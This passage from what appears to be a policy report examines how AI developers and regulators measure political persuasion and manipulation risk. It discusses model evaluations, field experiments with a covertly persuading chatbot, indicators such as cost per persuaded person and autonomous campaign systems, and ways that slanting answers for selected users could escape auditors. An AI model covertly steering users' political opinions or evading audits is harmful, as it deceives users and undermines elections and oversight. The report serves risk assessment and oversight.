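The evidence that most changes of opinion disappear within months supports part of this decision. But an election result lasts, and a manipulated election could do great damage without meeting a definition based on deaths and financial losses. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. Someone still has to measure the danger, and the developer has access to each model first.

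Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company calls the threshold exploratory. In 2026 it added lower thresholds to catch some other risks earlier, but none for manipulation. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little external accountability.

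To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in Britain. Some talked with a chatbot that was instructed to change their minds and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. The company measured opinions before and after, and recorded whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model beat the flashcards on most measures but did not significantly beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did not come near the level that would trigger a closer review, though the report does not give a number for that level.

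The comparison between the two models is weak evidence that manipulation isn't improving. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, as many as were in the whole chatbot group, the shares who signed a petition might have to differ by as much as 10 percentage points for the test to detect the difference reliably.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. A model's success at manipulating people on one kind of topic did not predict its success on others, and the models were least successful on health topics. King also warns that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in ordinary life.

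Some persuasion tests involve no people. In one from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 played a word game against an older, weaker model. It had to get its opponent to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself or letting the opponent guess it. It won 8 percent of games, and the earlier Grok 4 won 13 percent. xAI calls the game particularly simple and concludes from the poor score that the model poses no significant persuasion risk. But in the experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Grok 4 raised support for its side by 19 points on immigration and 13 points on the minimum wage, while campaign videos raised it by 13.5 and 6. A model can evidently lose most of these games and still persuade people better than a campaign video does.

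Other tests count how often a model tries to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* finds that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never try to persuade people of plainly harmful views, whereas even the model that tried least often in an August 2025 test did so about a quarter of the time. These counts are useful for judging safeguards, but a model that tries to persuade may not succeed. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, but Google DeepMind found no sign that this made it more effective.

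Regulators have so far left the measuring to companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models, but each company sets its own limit. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, hosts one developer's framework with the same four categories: manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk.

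In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, proposed tripwires, capabilities that would commit a developer to stronger safeguards if a model had them. Chen and colleagues cite him for the danger that a foreign actor could produce personalised political content on an unprecedented scale, causing civil unrest and a crisis of confidence in democracy. That scenario depends on reaching people as well as persuading them, so a survey score would be a poor tripwire for it.

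### Asking people what is persuasive

OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium persuasion risk in 2024. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI based the rating mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were. They argue that such judgments seldom match a message's actual effect, citing a 2018 study by communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe and the study of political practitioners' predictions.

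Suppose 60 of 100 readers already support a policy. Message A is a rousing statement of their views. Supporters rate it 5 out of 5 and opponents rate it 2, so it averages 3.8, and nobody changes sides. Message B calmly answers the opponents' main worry. Supporters rate it 4 and opponents rate it 3, so it averages 3.6, and four opponents change their minds. A gets the higher average, but only B persuades anyone. A developer that relied on ratings could therefore classify a dangerous model as safe, or a harmless one as dangerous.

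The solution is to ask people for their opinion on the issue, not their opinion of the message, and to compare their answers with those of a control group. Anthropic came closer to this in 2024 by asking people how much they supported a claim before and after they read an argument for it. But Chen and colleagues point out that repeat participants were much more common among people who read human-written arguments than among those who read AI-written ones, which could bias the comparison.

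### Seven indicators

A better set of measurements would cover exposure, cost and automation as well as persuasion. The table below uses this report's own thresholds for concern and its own ratings of operations on the Breakout Scale, a published measure of how far an influence operation has spread.

| Indicator | Latest value | Level that would cause concern | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
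| Effect in a field experiment | 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks | 0.10 standard deviations | AI companies, and researchers who build their own chatbot service |
| Field effect as a share of survey effect | 9% | 30% | The same |
| Share of adults who use chatbots for election information | 8% | 25% | Pollsters, and AI companies in more detail |
| Cost per persuaded person, including recruitment | $48 to $74 with a chatbot in 2025 | Under $10, with a million people recruited | Campaigns, researchers and ad platforms |
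| Correlation between simulated and true effects of one candidate's ads | Not measured | 0.5 | Anyone with a large archive of ad tests |
| AI system that writes, tests and revises messages without people | No known case with measured persuasion | Revised messages beat the best first-round message by 25% | AI companies and platforms |
| Spread of exposed operations on the Breakout Scale | Mostly categories 1 and 2 | Category 3 three times in a year, by networks that started without an audience | Platforms, AI companies and outside investigators |

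### Effects and exposure in ordinary life

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would matter because it could decide a close ballot measure. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations and support for a basic income by 21 points, so 0.10 corresponds to about 6 points. If a fifth of voters used the chatbot, the overall result would shift by a little over a point. Researchers could also detect an effect that large fairly cheaply, since about 650 people in the final survey, a quarter of the number Velez and colleagues had, would give an 80 percent chance of finding it.

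Even when the average effect is small, some messages can have a larger one. In a post hoc comparison, the covert assistant moved opinion by 0.057 standard deviations when it argued for a basic income and by 0.022 when it argued against one. Arguments in favour were easier to work into ordinary conversations. A company whose message suited everyday topics might therefore have a larger effect than the average.

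Researchers can use the ratio of field to survey effects to roughly forecast effects in ordinary use from a quick survey, but the ratio depends on which survey they choose. Comparing Velez and colleagues' covert effect with the open conversation in the same experiment gives a ratio of 9 percent. In their separate survey on Prolific, a single conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the two models behind the covert assistant. Comparing the covert effect with those results gives a ratio of 6 percent for DeepSeek and 4 percent for Claude.

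If the field effect is 30 percent of the survey effect, which is the concern level, a survey effect of 0.36 corresponds to a field effect of roughly 0.10. A model with a survey effect of 0.82 would reach that field effect at only 12 percent, so the ratio means little without the size of the survey effect. The ratio can also rise for a harmless reason. If people in surveys became warier of chatbots, the survey effect would fall, even though nobody outside the survey had become easier to persuade.

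Exposure could change faster than either of these. When designing their experiment, Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but only 60 percent did. Reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks without the features they added to encourage economic conversations. Exposure also depends heavily on the subject. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 percent of conversations on their service, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion, so a company would find it very hard to insert arguments about abortion unnoticed.

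Slanting answers to questions people already ask is easier. About 8 percent of American adults used chatbots for election information in October 2026, according to the Pew survey. If that rose to 25 percent, and slanted answers had the same effect as the biased account of social media in Velez and colleagues' side experiment, a single company with a quarter of the users could move average opinion on a question like basic income by about 0.6 points. All the companies together could move it by about 2.5 points. The share of users is an imperfect guide, though, because it includes people who only ask where to vote, and there is little to slant in that answer.

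The cost per persuaded person reflects both the cost of reaching people and the share who are persuaded. At $10 per persuaded person, the $600,000 annual budget in the Rybar-linked proposal would persuade 60,000 people, compared with 12,500 at $48. The price must hold for a million people, which rules out small, cheap sources such as Prolific.

This indicator is also the easiest to get wrong. Chen and colleagues' experts gave a median guess of only $7 per persuaded person for ordinary video ads, which is already below the $10 level, although evidence from real campaigns makes that hard to believe. The $10 level should therefore apply only to estimates based on effects measured outside a survey. And if everyone could persuade people for $7 each with ordinary ads, a chatbot that did it for $9 would add little danger.

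### Cheaper tests and automatic campaigns

If simulated respondents' predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true effects, they would be roughly as good as a $250,000 survey for choosing among a candidate's ads. Besides saving money, simulation would help a covert operator avoid detection. A foreign government has to hire a survey panel through a front, which someone might trace, but it can run a simulation secretly on its own computers.

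The main mistake here would be to rely on a correlation from the wrong kind of test, such as GPT-4's 0.85 across unrelated experiments, or from ads in a past election. Even with a perfect simulation, an operator would learn only which message works best on people who see it, and would still have to get people to see it.

An AI system that ran the whole cycle by itself would be a larger change. It would write messages, test them on real people and use the results to write better ones, without a person making choices between rounds. Parts of this exist, including the system that decided when fake personas should comment and Meta's training of an ad writer on past clicks. Nobody has published a case in which a system did all of it and measurably improved at changing opinions. OpenAI might notice part of this capability under "long-range autonomy", which its 2025 framework keeps as a research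 category. The category covers models that carry out long sequences of harmful actions without human direction, including deceiving people where necessary.

The 25 percent level separates learning from luck and simple selection. Picking the best of twelve free ads gives one about 40 percent better than average, without any revision. If the system then improved on that winner by 25 percent, it would have learned something from the results. Four such rounds would more than double the effect, but the gains may not continue. In Lee and colleagues' test, machine rewriting stopped helping after the first round.

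The comparison has to use new people, or the winner's curse will make any system appear to improve. Detecting a 25 percent gain would take about 930 people in each group for conversations that move opinion on a policy by 13 points, with good baseline questions, and about 56,000 for candidate ads. A developer could therefore find this capability with policy conversations long before anyone could demonstrate it with election ads. A system that improved only its click rate would not count, because clicks may have little to do with opinions.

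### How far exposed operations spread

Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, published the Breakout Scale in 2020 so that investigators could compare influence operations before anyone knew whether they had changed opinions. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several platforms without reaching new communities, or several communities on one platform |
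| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into the mainstream press or broadcasting |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Most of the AI-assisted networks in the earlier table belong near the bottom of the scale. The Chinese comments about data centres, which appeared on X and got little or no engagement, are in category 1. The posts promoting the Russian fake think tank are in category 2, because they appeared on five platforms but got few views. DC Weekly's false story about yachts reached category 5 when members of Congress repeated it.

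A single story in category 5 is weak evidence of a new capability, since operators could plant rumours with politicians long before language models existed. Networks with no existing audience repeatedly reaching category 3 would be more worrying. That would mean AI had helped solve the problem of distribution, which has held most of these networks back. One case could be luck, so the level in the table requires three cases in a year.

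The scale can exaggerate an operation's success. The Russian-speaking operator whose material aired daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic arguably qualifies for category 4, but the scale doesn't distinguish a broadcast the operator arranged from one an editor chose freely. News coverage of an operation's exposure can also spread its claims further than the operator did. An operation can reach any category without changing anyone's mind. A year with few rated operations is also weak evidence that few took place, because investigators can rate only the operations they find.

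### Should survey results trigger action?

Persuasiveness in surveys is a weak sign of danger because it has been high since 2025, while effects in ordinary use remain small. Another strong survey result would therefore not show that the situation had changed. Chatbots have been more persuasive than campaign videos and champion debaters, but there is no evidence that they have decided an election. On Meta, only about one in 113 people who saw an invitation with a gift card went on to have a conversation. At that rate, even if a new model doubled the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks in Chen and colleagues' survey, the lasting effect would average less than a tenth of a point across everyone who saw the invitation.

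Those who would act early reply that exposure could grow quickly once the capability exists. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le argue that people increasingly treat AI systems as authorities on politics, and that a malicious actor who gained control of one could rapidly launch a mass campaign. The actor would not need to recruit an audience, because people would already be using the system. Kalla also worked on the eight-week field experiment, which found that covert persuasion had little effect. This finding is compatible with the warning, which concerns what might happen if people came to depend on chatbots for political advice, because the experiment reflects how people used them in 2026.

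Surveys also give results sooner than field experiments. Velez and colleagues began enrolling people in June 2026 and published in late November. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* shows that Google published or updated the documentation for several models in that time, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. If developers waited for a field experiment on every model, the model would often be out of date before the results arrived. Developers also can't undo the release of a model that anyone can download, and a model small enough to run on a laptop has already matched an older GPT-4o at persuasion.

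Surveys are useful as a first screen. If a survey shows a large jump, say 50% more persuasion than the previous model produced, the developer should run a field test and check how its users encounter political content. The 50% figure is this report's own. Developers shouldn't treat the survey result as proof of danger, because they would then have to restrict nearly every current model, including for the many people who use these models to understand a ballot.

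### Who would see the danger first?

Simulated respondents and automatic campaigns could give the earliest warning, because a developer can test for both before releasing a model. A rise in the number of people who ask chatbots about elections would also come before most of the harm. Field experiments can give warning if researchers run them on volunteers before anyone tries the same on the public. The cost per persuaded person gives less warning, because once researchers can persuade people cheaply, so can everyone else. The spread of exposed operations is a late sign, because a network that has reached category 3 several times may already have done damage.

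Outsiders can run surveys, buy ads to measure recruitment costs and poll people about their use of chatbots. They can't see the logs of an AI agent that runs fake accounts, or how many users received a slanted answer. AI companies and social media platforms hold those records, but neither has all of them. An AI company can see the messages its model writes but usually not how many people read them. The platform has that number but can't see which model wrote the messages. If the operator runs an open model on its own computers, only the platform, of the two, has any records. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments if a model crosses one of its thresholds and poses a serious risk to the public, but the company itself decides when that has happened.

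Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could catch a company that slants its own chatbot by regularly sending it the same questions and looking for a shift towards one side. A company that pushed a general political leaning would be easier to catch than one that pushed a single policy, because the bias would affect more answers. Auditors would be less likely to notice a chatbot that slanted its answers only for selected users, such as undecided voters in one state, unless some of those users shared their conversations.
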